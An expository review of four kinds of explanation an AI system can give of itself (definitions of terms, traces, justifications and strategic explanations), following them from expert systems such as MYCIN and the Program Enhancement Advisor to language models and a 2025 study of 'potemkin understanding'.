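# Four kinds of explanation an AI system can give, and what each requires of the system

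## Where the four kinds of explanation come from

An AI system can explain itself in four ways. It can define a term as it uses that term (terminological explanation), set out the steps and data behind a particular conclusion (trace explanation), give the principles or causes that make its knowledge sound (justification), or describe how it chooses what to do next (strategic explanation). Researchers separated the four between the late 1970s and the 1990s while building expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in one field using knowledge people have written down, usually as if-then rules. They found that each kind of explanation requires different information, and that a program can give good answers without it. People now ask for the same kinds of explanation from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which store knowledge in a very different form.

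All four kinds of explanation are accounts a system gives of itself. The word "explanation" also covers accounts of things in the world, which programs can give too. Southwick's survey of the field, *Explaining reasoning* (1991), gives the example of rain explaining why a dog comes in soaking wet. Chandrasekaran's *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (1990) lists programs that explain scientific and medical data this way, including INTERNIST, which proposes diseases to account for symptoms, and DENDRAL, which proposes molecular structures to account for spectroscopic readings. After a program gives a diagnosis, a physician may ask how it arrived at that disease, or why anyone should believe the rule it used. To answer, the program has to examine its own knowledge and its record of the run, which is a different process from matching diseases to symptoms.

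### Rules and weights

An expert system stores its rules in a knowledge base, separate from the general-purpose inference engine that applies them to the facts of a case, which the user supplies, to draw conclusions. The standard example is MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on drugs against infection. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) works through one of its rules, number 543. The rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence for organisms including E. coli (0.4) and a species of Klebsiella (0.2). The rule's author chose these numbers, called certainty factors, which combine an estimate of probability with a judgement of how much it would matter to overlook the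 organism.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism that is causing a patient's meningitis. It collects every rule that concludes something about the organism and tries them in numerical order. When it reaches rule 543, it must check the rule's four conditions, so each condition becomes a new goal. For the steroids condition, it finds rule 395, which concludes that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The next goal is therefore to establish whether the patient is immunosuppressed. Rule 343 concludes that a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection) is not immunosuppressed. The program then asks the physician whether the patient is a compromised host. In the consultation that Clancey prints, the physician answers no. MYCIN concludes that the patient is not immunosuppressed and therefore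 has not received corticosteroids, so rule 543 fails on its fourth condition.

The program records such a chain in its execution trace, which MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands used to produce their replies. The procedure does not require the program to think as a doctor does. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, states that a rule-based consultant need not be a psychological model of a human being.

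A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetical operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It has no list of rules to consult. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a text, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. Further training on instructions and graded answers adjusts the same weights. The network reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

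Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so this text can change the answer. MYCIN's engine made its execution trace by recording the rules it applied. A chain of thought looks similar, but it is more text generated by the same weights, and it may or may not match the computation that determined the answer.

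The difference in storage affects every kind of explanation. Anyone can open MYCIN's knowledge base and read rule 543, but no single weight in a language model encodes the fact that steroids raise the risk of infection. Pretorius's student review, *A Brief Overview of Explanations in Expert and Recommender Systems*, describes the weights of neural networks in general as a matrix of numbers from which explanations are hard to extract. This matters to users because, as Reinhard and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, people have trouble detecting a language model's errors when they cannot see the rationale behind its output.

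### What clinicians asked in 1979

One early list of users' questions came from people trying out the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Physicians find digitalis difficult to administer because the useful dose is close to the poisonous one and patients vary a great deal. In the spring of 1979, William Swartout, who was working on the program's explanations, asked medical students and fellows (physicians in specialist training) to run the program and say aloud any questions they had. He answered them himself and kept tapes and transcripts of the sessions.

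Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reports three kinds of question from users. Some were about the program's methods. One user asked how it calculated its "body store goal", the amount of the drug it was aiming for in the body, because the figure was slightly lower than expected. Other questions asked for a justification. A user reading the recommendations asked why the dose was temporarily reduced, and Swartout replied that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Users also asked what terms meant. When the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, one user was unsure whether "stable" included kidneys that were working abnormally but steadily, which it did.

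This evidence is thin, and Swartout says plainly that he attempted no formal analysis. He gives no counts, so we can't tell which sorts of question were common. The same person answered the questions and sorted them, and all the users came from medicine. Swartout says only that the questions "included" these three sorts, so there may have been others, such as questions about strategy, which his list omits. But the transcripts do show that clinicians working with a real program asked all three sorts of question unprompted.

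Swartout compared the list with the questions the program could answer. The Advisor's explanation routines translated its code, and the trace of its execution, into English, so they could answer questions about its methods. For instance, they could report that the program sets a reduction factor of 0.75 when the level of calcium in the blood is above 10. They could not give the medical reason for the reduction, because the programmer had used that reason to write the code but had not needed to include it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe, which works whether or not the cook knows what the baking powder is for. His remedy was XPLAIN, a system that writes the consulting program and records the reasons for its choices as it does so. He designed it to justify the program's methods and left confusion about terms to others.

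### From three roles of knowledge to four kinds of explanation

William Clancey ran into the same gap at Stanford. He joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he was puzzling over a rule that forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under seven. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but still could not understand why the rule was correct. Instead of a definition, he needed the rule's justification, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth.

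He later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. In a 1983 analysis, he sorted the missing knowledge into three roles, using rule 543 as the example. Strategy is the plan that orders goals and hypotheses, such as a deliberate decision to ask about steroids before alcoholism. Structure is the set of abstractions that classify the contents of the rules and give a strategy something to refer to. For example, taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and the organisms in the rule belong to a class called gram-negative rods. Support is whatever justifies the rule, which in this case is that steroids impair the immune response and leave the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

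Clancey classified the knowledge that MYCIN lacked. His list omits traces because MYCIN could already produce them. In the late 1980s a group under B. Chandrasekaran at Ohio State University classified explanations instead. An early paper from the group numbered them types 1, 2 and 3. The 1990 report calls them trace-based explanation, knowledge justification and strategic explanation, and illustrates them with invented dialogues. In one, a program concludes that a patient has cholestasis, a failure of bile to flow. When the user asks why, the program gives a trace-based explanation, citing the patient's high bilirubin, jaundice and X-rays. If the user then asks why high bilirubin indicates cholestasis, the question is no longer about this patient, and answering it requires a justification of the rule. In another dialogue, the user asks why the program never considered portal hypertension.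 The strategic explanation is that the program had already ruled out circulatory diseases, and it skips the special cases of anything it has ruled out.

According to Chandrasekaran, a system's builders can in principle attach a justification to each piece of knowledge as they enter it. But they generally cannot prepare traces and strategic explanations in advance, because these report what the program did during a run, and there are too many possible runs.

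Southwick arrived at nearly the same three categories a year later, calling them reasoning trace, strategic and deep explanations. The survey gives an example answer of each kind for a car maintenance system that has concluded that a clogged fuel filter caused the engine to die. The definition at the end of this list is an addition to the example.

- Trace: the user reported that the engine spluttered, and the system has a rule that if the engine coughs, the filter may be at fault.
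- Strategic: there are three engine subsystems to check, and the system began with the fuel system because the symptoms made a fault there likely.
- Justification: a clogged filter prevents petrol from reaching the carburettor, and without petrol the engine fails.
- Terminological (added): an engine "coughs" when it fires unevenly while running, and a report of spluttering counts as coughing.

The added definition supplies something missing from Southwick's trace. The user says "spluttered", the rule uses "coughs", and the conclusion depends on the two words meaning the same thing. A driver who meant something else by "spluttered" could read an accurate trace, agree with every step and still end up with the wrong repair.

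Southwick also puts the distinctions into symbols, which shows that they don't depend on cars or medicine. Take a knowledge base that contains the fact P and the rules P → R and R → S. The system deduces S, and its trace explanation is "S because P, P → R and R → S". A strategic explanation gives the reason the system used P → R when it did, for example that it selects rules from left to right. A deep explanation gives the reason P → R is true, perhaps that P → P′ and P′ → R. P′ is not in the knowledge base from which the system derived S, so a system can always derive S correctly and still be unable to explain why the rule holds. Explanation of the world would go in the opposite direction, from an observed S to P, the hypothesis that accounts for it.

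Both of these three-part lists omit questions about terms, which Swartout had recorded in 1979. But the designers of Explainable Expert Systems, the successor to XPLAIN, gave definitions of terms a separate place in the system's knowledge. *Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999), a review that links experiments, mostly with users of knowledge-based systems, to theories of learning and argument, lists four kinds of explanation by adding terminological explanation to the other three.

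### Where the lists agree

| Kind | Swartout | Clancey | Chandrasekaran | Southwick | Gregor and Benbasat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminological | meaning of terms | structure, in part | none | none | terminological |
| Trace | methods | none | trace-based | reasoning trace | trace |
| Justification | justification | support | knowledge justification | deep | justification |
| Strategic | none | strategy | strategic | strategic | strategic |

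Justification is the only kind that appears in every list, under four different names. Strategy is in every list except Swartout's. Some of the matches are less exact than they look in the table. Swartout's questions about methods are broader than a trace, since the Advisor could describe how it checks calcium in general, without referring to a particular patient. Clancey's structure is harder to place. Southwick matches it with trace explanation, reasoning that it is the knowledge available to a trace. But Clancey's own examples are classifications of findings and diseases, and ten years later he described structure as a vocabulary of relations, so it seems at least as close to the meaning of terms.

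Everyday words such as "explain" and "justify" cause more confusion than the technical terms. In 1983 Clancey used the two as synonyms. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, contrasts them but then allows that a justification might be one type of explanation. Pretorius calls a log of the rules MYCIN invoked a justification, and an answer to "why do you need to know this?" a strategic explanation, while Southwick classifies both as reasoning traces. It is safer to classify an explanation by the information it draws on than by its label or the wording of the question, since a "why" question can call for a trace, a justification or a strategy.

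In the 1993 retrospective, Clancey judges that his framework of strategy, structure and support holds up, but he no longer thinks of support as an objective record of why a rule is true. Any number of rationalisations for a rule are possible, and he would now use a justification to state what was wrong with the previous version of the model, given how people had used it. On this view, a rule's justification can change even if the rule doesn't.

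By the time Gregor and Benbasat published, interest in explanation had declined along with expert systems. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes an "explainability winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, when researchers mostly reused earlier methods in new applications. The four kinds predate language models and were conceived for programs whose knowledge a person could read. Reinhard and colleagues reviewed 107 experimental studies of how users respond to explanations, and they call for new types of explanation designed for generative AI and AI agents.

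## What each kind answers, what it needs and what would make it wrong

The four kinds of explanation make claims about different things, so they fail in different ways.

| Kind | Typical question | Information the system must hold | Does it exist before the run? | What would make the explanation false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminological | What do you mean by "stable"? | The meaning its rules give to the term | Yes | The system uses the term in another sense |
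| Trace | How did you reach this conclusion? | A record of the data, rules and steps in this run | No, the run creates it | The run went differently |
| Justification | Why does this finding support that conclusion? | The principles, causes or evidence behind the rule or recommendation | Usually, though a system may have to work out the causes in a new case afterwards | The argument is unsound, even if the report of the run is correct |
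| Strategic | Why did you check that first? | Control knowledge, and a record of how it applied in this run | The control knowledge does, but the record does not | The system would choose differently in similar cases |

A terminological explanation has to match the system's own usage, even where ordinary usage differs. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor counted kidney function as "stable" even if it was abnormal, as long as it was steady. If the program had told a physician that "stable" meant "normal", the physician might have accepted this false explanation and then given the program the wrong answer. Experts as well as beginners have reason to ask about terms. Paris notes in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on the successor to XPLAIN, that experts may want to check whether the system uses a term as they do.

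A trace explanation describes a single run. In the meningitis consultation that Clancey printed, MYCIN's rule 543 failed because the patient had not received corticosteroids. An explanation that gave the type of infection as the reason would be false, even though the rule did fail.

A justification can be wrong even when the system did exactly what it reports. Suppose a program advises a tax cut because one of its rules links tax cuts to smaller trade deficits. Chandrasekaran offers a possible justification for such a rule: tax cuts encourage saving and investment, which raise production, which lowers prices and increases exports. An economist who rejects one link in this chain rejects the justification, but the trace is still correct. Builders can store the reasons for a rule in advance, but they usually can't store every causal chain that might connect a disease to a new patient's symptoms.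 A diagnostic system therefore needs a causal model to work out the chain, which it may do after reaching its diagnosis by other means.

Strategic explanations are generalisations, so one run is not enough to confirm them. Southwick's imaginary car-maintenance system checked the fuel system first, and the order of its checks is recorded. But the claim that it did so because the symptoms pointed to the fuel system implies that with other symptoms it would have started somewhere else. If it always starts with the fuel system, the explanation is false, however well it fits this run. Testing the explanation requires looking at other cases that share the features the strategy mentions, or at the control knowledge itself.

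Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, ask for fidelity, meaning that an explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. They ensure it by building the text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. If a programmer writes the text in advance, later changes to the program can make it untrue. Fidelity is enough for a definition, a trace or a strategic explanation, because these only report on the system. A justification also has to be a good argument, and a system can faithfully report a bad reason. A reconstructed explanation, composed afterwards to make a conclusion plausible, can contain a good argument that the system didn't use to reach it.

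### Separate stores in Explainable Expert Systems

Building explanations from the system's own knowledge is easier if the different sorts of knowledge are separate. According to Paris, the rules of conventional expert systems mix facts about the field, problem-solving knowledge and terminology. They also come with no record of how the builder derived them, the same gap as in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. The Explainable Expert Systems project, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, divided this material into four stores:

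- Terminology and domain facts: definitions of the terms in the field, and the relations between the things they refer to.
- Problem-solving plans: each plan has a description of the goal it can achieve and a sequence of steps for achieving it.
- Design record: an account of how an automatic "program writer" turned general plans into specific actions. Paris calls it the design history.
- Execution trace: a record of what the finished program did in one run.

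Terminological explanations use the terminology and domain facts. Justifications use the design record and the facts and plans it connects. Paris describes both of these uses directly, and the other two follow from what the other stores contain. Trace explanations use the execution trace. Strategic explanations use the plans, which contain the system's general way of tackling a problem. They also use the execution trace if the user asks why things happened in a particular order in this run.

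The project's main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, or PEA, a prototype that suggested improvements to programs written in the language Lisp. PEA dealt only with style and did not analyze what a program was for. One of its suggestions was to replace setq with setf, both Lisp commands for storing a value. PEA could have used a single rule to suggest that replacement, but it would then have had no information about why the change was an improvement.

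Instead, PEA had a general plan for enhancing a characteristic of a program by applying transformations that enhance it. The program writer replaced "characteristic" with maintainability, which is how easily programmers can look after the code. It then found no plan for applying a whole class of transformations at once, so it divided the class into two. It used a definition from the domain facts to redescribe one part, then listed that part's members individually, which led it to the change from setq to setf. It recorded each step in the design record.

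### The setq and setf dialogue, line by line

Paris prints an eleven-line dialogue between PEA and a user, and states that the system actually produced the examples in the report. In line 1, PEA prompts the user for the characteristics of the program to improve. The user answers "maintainability" in line 2, and in line 3 PEA recommends replacing (setq x 1) with (setf x 1), without yet giving an explanation.

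When the user asks "Why?" in line 4, PEA replies in line 5 that it is trying to enhance maintainability by applying transformations that do so, and that setq-to-setf is one of them. This is mainly a justification, since it derives the recommendation from a general plan, and PEA took it from the design record. But the part about trying to enhance maintainability is specific to this session. It is true only because the user asked for maintainability in line 2, and would have been false if the user had chosen readability.

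The design record listed six goals for the replacement, ranging from "apply the setq-to-setf transformation" up to "enhance the program". PEA inferred from the session that the user shared two of them, enhancing the program and enhancing its maintainability. It mentioned maintainability, the more specific of the two, to leave out reasoning the user already knew. Naming any of the other goals would also have been correct, so the choice affected only how useful the answer was.

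In line 6, the user asks "Why?" again. PEA replies in line 7 by defining a maintainability-enhancing transformation as one that replaces a construct with another of more general use. It adds that setf can assign a value to any "generalized variable", but setq only to a "simple variable". This answer is a justification built from a definition and two domain facts.

The definition accurately describes how PEA uses the term, because the program writer used it in that sense when it derived the recommendation. It may still fail as a reason for changing the code. Paris concedes in a footnote that some users may not think replacing setq with setf makes a program more maintainable. Such a user can accept that PEA equates maintainability with generality and still think this is a mistake. Among the facts that Paris lists, the link between the two appears only as a definition, so PEA would have no deeper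 reason to give. Paris also writes that the system's explanations are guaranteed to be accurate because they come from its underlying knowledge. That guarantee covers whether an explanation matches PEA's knowledge and behavior, but not whether the knowledge is correct.

The remaining questions are about the term "generalized variable". In line 8, the user asks what it means. PEA explains in line 9 that a simple variable is a storage location named by a symbol, and that a generalized variable is a location that any accessor function can name. (An accessor function picks out part of a data structure.) The user replies "Huh?" in line 10, and in line 11 PEA gives an example, the two halves of a Lisp pair. Both of PEA's answers are terminological explanations.

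PEA could interpret "Huh?" because it kept a dialogue history, a record of its explanations and what each was meant to achieve. The history showed that line 9 was a definition, so PEA tried a different approach. This history amounts to a fifth store, but it contains information about the conversation, not about how PEA arrived at its advice. Chandrasekaran similarly separates the content of an explanation from its fit to the user, and argues that good presentation can't make up for inadequate content.

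The dialogue has no complete trace explanation and no strategic one. A trace might have listed the expressions PEA examined before it found (setq x 1), and a strategic explanation might have given PEA's reason for suggesting this change before any other. The evidence for the design is limited. Paris describes the systems built with it as "demonstration-size" and reports no trial that measured whether users understood or benefited from the explanations.

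### Three readings of one "Why?"

The "Why?" in line 6 is ambiguous. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation from the social sciences, describes a why-question as having a presupposition, which is the fact that the answer has to explain. "Why did they do that?" presupposes that they did it. A bare "Why?" leaves the presupposition out, and the listener has to supply it. Paris gives three possible readings of line 6, and each of them calls for a different kind of explanation:

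- Why is setq-to-setf a transformation that enhances maintainability? This asks for a justification, which PEA gave in line 7.
- Why enhance maintainability by applying transformations of this sort? This is a question about method, and a strategic explanation would answer it with PEA's general plan for improving any characteristic of a program.
- Why are you trying to enhance maintainability at all? Here a trace is enough, since the user asked for it in line 2.

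MYCIN would have taken the question to be about the current goal, because its WHY command moved up from that goal to the one above it. Paris writes that most people would take the question to be about the statement they had just heard. PEA also interpreted it that way, by looking up its last explanation in the dialogue history.

Moore and Paris, in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, print a conversation between people that fits this claim. A student is writing a C procedure to swap the values of two variables, and a teaching assistant tells him to pass it their addresses. He asks "Why?", and she replies that otherwise the procedure will just swap its own local copies. He asks "How come?", and she explains that C gives a procedure copies of its arguments. Both questions are about what she has just told him. If she had interpreted them as MYCIN would, she might have reminded him that he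 was trying to write a swap procedure. This is an extract from one conversation, and neither work gives figures for how people interpret a bare "Why?".

Users normally typed WHY when MYCIN had interrupted them with a question and they wanted to know what the answer was for. MYCIN's reading of WHY suits that situation. After a recommendation, the user normally knows the goal already and is more likely to doubt the advice.

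Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, classifies explanations by the knowledge behind them rather than by the question asked. PEA's explanations support this approach. In another version of the dialogue, which Moore and Paris also print, PEA gives the same justification without being asked "Why?", by including the comparison of setq and setf in its first recommendation.

Gilbert's own classification has twelve categories instead of four. It combines three levels of knowledge (the particular case, the field, and the theory behind it) with four types. Definitions and examples fall under different types, so lines 9 and 11 of the PEA dialogue would count as different kinds of answer. That distinction is useful to someone programming a system to rephrase itself. It doesn't change how to test whether the answers are true, because both would be wrong if PEA used "generalized variable" in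 some other sense.

### "Why not?", "why this instead?" and "what if?"

Users also ask why something did not happen. Gilbert points out that a normal trace can't answer this, because it contains only the rules that succeeded. Recording the rules that failed is only part of the solution. A conclusion the system reached usually has one explanation, the deductions that led to it. But there are indefinitely many reasons why the system did not reach some other conclusion, and most would seem irrelevant to the user. The system therefore also needs a way to select the relevant ones.

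This makes "why not?" harder to answer than "why?", but the answers still belong to the four kinds. If a physician asks why MYCIN did not use rule 543 to infer E. coli, the answer is a trace showing that the condition about steroids failed. In Chandrasekaran's example, a program skipped portal hypertension because it had ruled out circulatory diseases, so the answer is strategic. If a car-maintenance system ignored a driver's report because it did not count "shuddering" as "coughing", the answer is terminological. Sometimes the system has no rule about the matter, and the answer is again a trace, showing that the search for a rule found nothing.

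In a contrastive question, the user names the alternative, as in "Why this drug instead of the one I usually take?" People seem to ask such questions readily. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) collected questions from people who watched videos of three planning problems, in which a program had worked out a sequence of actions. Of the questions about the planning system or its plan, only eleven fell outside the contrastive categories, five "how" questions and six "what" questions.

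Naming an alternative gives the system a way to judge which facts are relevant, which a plain "why not?" does not. Moore and Paris mention that PEA's knowledge base contained many differences between setq and setf. PEA reported only the difference in generality, because that was the one that mattered for maintainability. A contrast thus helps select what to include, and in PEA's case the result was a justification.

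Answering a counterfactual question requires information that the original run did not produce. Suppose the Digitalis Therapy Advisor has reduced a dose because the patient's calcium level was 11, and the physician asks what it would have done at 9. The physician can read the rule, which applies the reduction only above 10, or run the program again with the new figure. An answer that describes the steps the program would take is a trace of a hypothetical run, and it is false if a real run with that input would take different steps. If the answer gives only the new dose, it is a prediction of the system's output. It fits none of the four kinds because it contains no definition, steps, reasons or strategy, and anyone who can run the system can obtain it without looking inside.

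Modern surveys often classify explanations by the question they answer. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) puts "what" and "why" in one group and "why not" and "what if" in another, and adds explanations of how to improve an outcome. These are largely counterfactuals, chosen because the user wants a different result. *Questioning the AI* (2020), which matches technical methods to users' questions, shows why the form of a question is a poor guide to the content of the explanation. One of its methods extracts if-then rules that approximate an opaque model, and the same rules can answer "how", "why", "why not" and "what if". The paper also warns that an approximation, such as a decision tree, may not cover certain cases. A trace taken from the approximation could then misdescribe what the model did.

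### Longer lists

Chandrasekaran adds two more kinds to the original three. "Problem-level" explanation relates a conclusion to the system's task. The user of a diagnostic program, for example, may want assurance that its answer meets the goals of diagnosis. "Model-based" explanation gives a plausible chain of causes behind a conclusion, whether or not the system used causal reasoning to reach it. Both argue that a conclusion is sound, so this report treats both as justifications. A user may want a justification for a particular conclusion as well as for the rules behind it.

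The Explanation Ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can use to classify explanations, has a much longer list. *Explanation Ontology* (2020) began with nine types from the research literature, and the ontology's *Explanation Types* catalogue now has fifteen. *MetaExplainer* (2025) uses the ontology to choose a type of explanation that suits the user's question, a method that can produce it and a template for the text. Having many types based on what users ask makes sense for that purpose, but the list looks rather different when sorted by content.

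| Types in the Explanation Ontology | Content |
|---|---|
| Trace-based, rationale, contextual | Trace: the steps, data and circumstances behind a decision |
| Scientific, statistical, case-based | Justification: studies, frequencies and earlier cases that support a recommendation |
| Contrastive, everyday | Any of the four kinds, compared with an alternative or put in familiar terms |
| Counterfactual | A trace of another run, or only its output |
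| Simulation-based, impact | A prediction about the world |
| Data | A trace, if about the data used in one decision; otherwise the origin of the system's knowledge |
| Fairness, safety and performance, responsibility | How people built and tested the system, and who answers for it |

Chandrasekaran suggests that a system might justify a rule by citing a textbook page, recalling the last patient with these symptoms, or reporting that the trade deficit fell after 68% of tax cuts. These justifications correspond fairly well to the ontology's scientific, case-based and statistical types. But a statistic, such as the proportion of patients who recover from a disease, justifies a recommendation only if the recommendation depends on it.

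Simulation-based and impact explanations answer questions such as what will happen if the user follows the advice. They describe the patient or the economy, not the system, so they belong with explanations of the world. The categories also overlap. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), which set out an earlier version of the list, notes that a simulation-based explanation can have statistical and trace-based elements.

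Fairness, safety and responsibility do add new content. A user may want to know what the developers did to avoid bias, how they tested the system, or whom to contact for a human review of a decision. None of the four stores in Explainable Expert Systems would contain the answers. Builders can add this information, and some did so early. Southwick describes Joe, a 1989 system that recorded the author of each data entry to answer "who" questions. But this information is about the people and procedures around a system, and those people can supply it without examining how the system reasons.

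Training data is a borderline case. For a system that learned from examples, a record of those examples is the closest thing to a design record. It shows where the system's knowledge came from, but it justifies that knowledge only if someone also argues that such examples are a reliable guide.

The Explanation Ontology also gives each type a formal condition that software can check. The condition for trace-based explanation allows only decision trees and knowledge-based systems, so a neural network would not qualify. The catalogue prints the same condition for six types (everyday, fairness, impact, rationale, responsibility, and safety and performance) and another for both counterfactual and data explanations. The written descriptions differ, so this may be a copying error, but software that relied on the printed conditions could not distinguish types that share one.

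The catalogue has no type of explanation for the meaning of a term or for strategy. The user who asked PEA what a generalized variable was could get only an "everyday" explanation, which draws on general knowledge and may not match how PEA used the term.

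## Defining the terms a system uses

A person who asks what a term means may want its general meaning or the way the program uses it. A textbook can give the general meaning to a student who has never met the word. A specialist who has used the word for years needs to know which cases the program counts as falling under it. The clinician who asked in 1979 what "stable" kidney function covered already knew the word, so the answer had to come from how the Digitalis Therapy Advisor used it.

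Experts can easily fail to ask what a term means because, unlike novices, they recognize it and supply their own meaning. MYCIN asked physicians whether the patient was a "compromised host", and a "no" led it to conclude that the patient had not received corticosteroids. Two physicians who disagree about whether mild diabetes makes someone a compromised host could get different results for the same patient. Both execution traces would be accurate, and neither physician would have a reason to question the term.

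### Reading a definition off a network

Explainable Expert Systems stored its definitions as a network of concepts, in the style of KL-ONE, an earlier representation language. According to Paris, the concepts form a hierarchy. An "is-a" link connects each concept to the more general one above it, and roles connect it to other concepts. In PEA, the Lisp advisor, a transformation is a kind of decomposable object with two roles, a left-hand side and a right-hand side, and a program construct fills each one. In the change from setq to setf, setq fills the left-hand role and setf fills the right.

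PEA's user asked about the term "generalized variable". The relevant part of the network is small:

- A storage location has a name, which is an s-expression (any well-formed Lisp expression).
- A simple variable is a storage location whose name is a symbol, such as x.
- A generalized variable is a storage location whose name is an accessor function, such as car, which picks out the first half of a Lisp pair.

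A program can define "generalized variable" by following its is-a link up to "storage location" and then finding the role that sets the two apart. Both have a "named-by" role, which any s-expression can fill for a storage location but only an accessor function can fill for a generalized variable. Combining the parent concept with this restriction gives the definition "a storage location that an accessor function can name." Philosophers have defined terms this way since Aristotle, by giving the wider class and then the difference. To give an example instead, the program can move down the network to particular accessor functions.

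An expert might still ask whether x is a generalized variable, since PEA recommended (setf x 1) and x is a plain symbol. Common Lisp treats it as one, and the recommendation would make no sense otherwise. PEA's wording answers the question only for a reader who knows whether a plain symbol counts as an accessor function. But because the network is stored, the user could ask about "accessor function" next.

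### Using the same definition to reason and to explain

A definition explains a system only if the system reasons with it. PEA met this requirement because it gave the user the same definition of a maintainability-enhancing transformation that the program writer had used to derive the change from setq to setf.

If a builder changed that definition so that a transformation enhanced maintainability only when it made the code shorter, the program writer would derive different recommendations, and PEA's explanations would change to match. Paris describes maintenance similarly, with builders editing the definitions or plans and the program writer deriving the system again. An entry in a separate glossary could match every textbook and still be wrong about how the program uses the term.

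XPLAIN, the predecessor of Explainable Expert Systems, could justify a recommendation from medical principles, but its definitions were implicit and tied to particular problem-solving methods. For example, a method might reduce the dose after any finding that makes a patient more sensitive to the drug, and list those findings in its own conditions. The conditions would in effect define "sensitivity", but the program would have no separate concept of sensitivity to describe when a user asks. A second method that needed the concept would have to define it again, and the two definitions might differ. If definitions are stored separately, every plan can refer to the same one.

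### Clancey's doubts about stored meanings

Definitions in a network lead to other concepts in the network, and eventually the chain stops. Looking back in 1993, Clancey thought he and his colleagues had been too quick to call the contents of such a network knowledge. One of his examples is "alcoholism" in MYCIN. Some rules put the clause about the patient's age before the one about alcoholism, so that the program would not ask about drinking when the patient was a small child. The builders could instead have written a rule stating that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. Such a rule seems to make part of the word's meaning explicit, but Clancey asked in what sense it made the meaning any clearer, since MYCIN had no understanding of alcoholism to begin with.

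MYCIN matched the word "alcoholism" against the same word in other rules. If the builders had replaced it everywhere with an arbitrary code, the program would have drawn the same conclusions from the same answers. The physicians who wrote the rules and those who answered the questions supplied the meaning. Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought a more accurate title would have described them as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

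This objection weakens terminological explanation less than it might seem to. PEA's definition of a generalized variable only describes how PEA sorts cases, so it can be correct even if PEA understands nothing. The objection is more serious for terms that the program relies on the user to apply. MYCIN, for example, had no criterion of its own to give an expert for a finding it simply asked about. The accurate definition would be that a patient has the finding if the physician types "yes".

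In his 1983 analysis, Clancey also noted that represented concepts tend to become more general as builders add to a knowledge base, which he called concept broadening. For example, if a team adds a rule classing patients with severe burns as compromised hosts, every older rule that mentions compromised hosts will apply to burn patients too, even though its wording hasn't changed. Whoever wrote the older rule may never have considered burn patients and may have chosen its certainty factor with other patients in mind.

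By 1993, Clancey believed that broadening was inherent in this kind of change and that choosing a representation carefully could not prevent it. He suggested that tools for keeping design rationales, grounded in a library of cases, could take it into account. The library would also show users where the term had applied in practice. A definition that was once accurate still needs to be checked against what the system does now.

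### Correct definitions and faulty use in language models

A language model has no stored entry for a term that it must consult both to define the term and to use it. It generates a definition if a user asks what a slant rhyme is, and an example if the user asks for one. The same weights produce both, but nothing in the design ensures that the example fits the definition.

Researchers can compare a model's definitions and uses of a term with the accepted meaning, or they can compare the definitions with the model's own uses. For example, a model might define a haiku as three lines of five, eight and five syllables, and always write haikus that way. Its definition and its haikus would both be wrong, since the middle line should have seven syllables, but the definition would still be a faithful terminological explanation because it matches how the model uses the word.

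*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) mainly makes the first comparison. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each use as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f\* as the correct interpretation. People's misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will get them all wrong in the same way, so a short test can expose the mistake. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they have f\*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it answers the keystone correctly although its f differs from f\*.

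As a first test of understanding, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, generate an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

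The models got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, and failed about 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Guessing would get half the classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate to make 1 mean chance, and reported it as 0.55. They did not double the other two rates. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly answers that the word doesn't rhyme.

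A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Both criticisms are fair, and they weaken the claim that no human would fail this way. The reply also argues that doubling makes the numbers look worse than they are, but it halves all three rates when only the classification rate needed halving. Its writer still accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly, and doubts that people would do as poorly.

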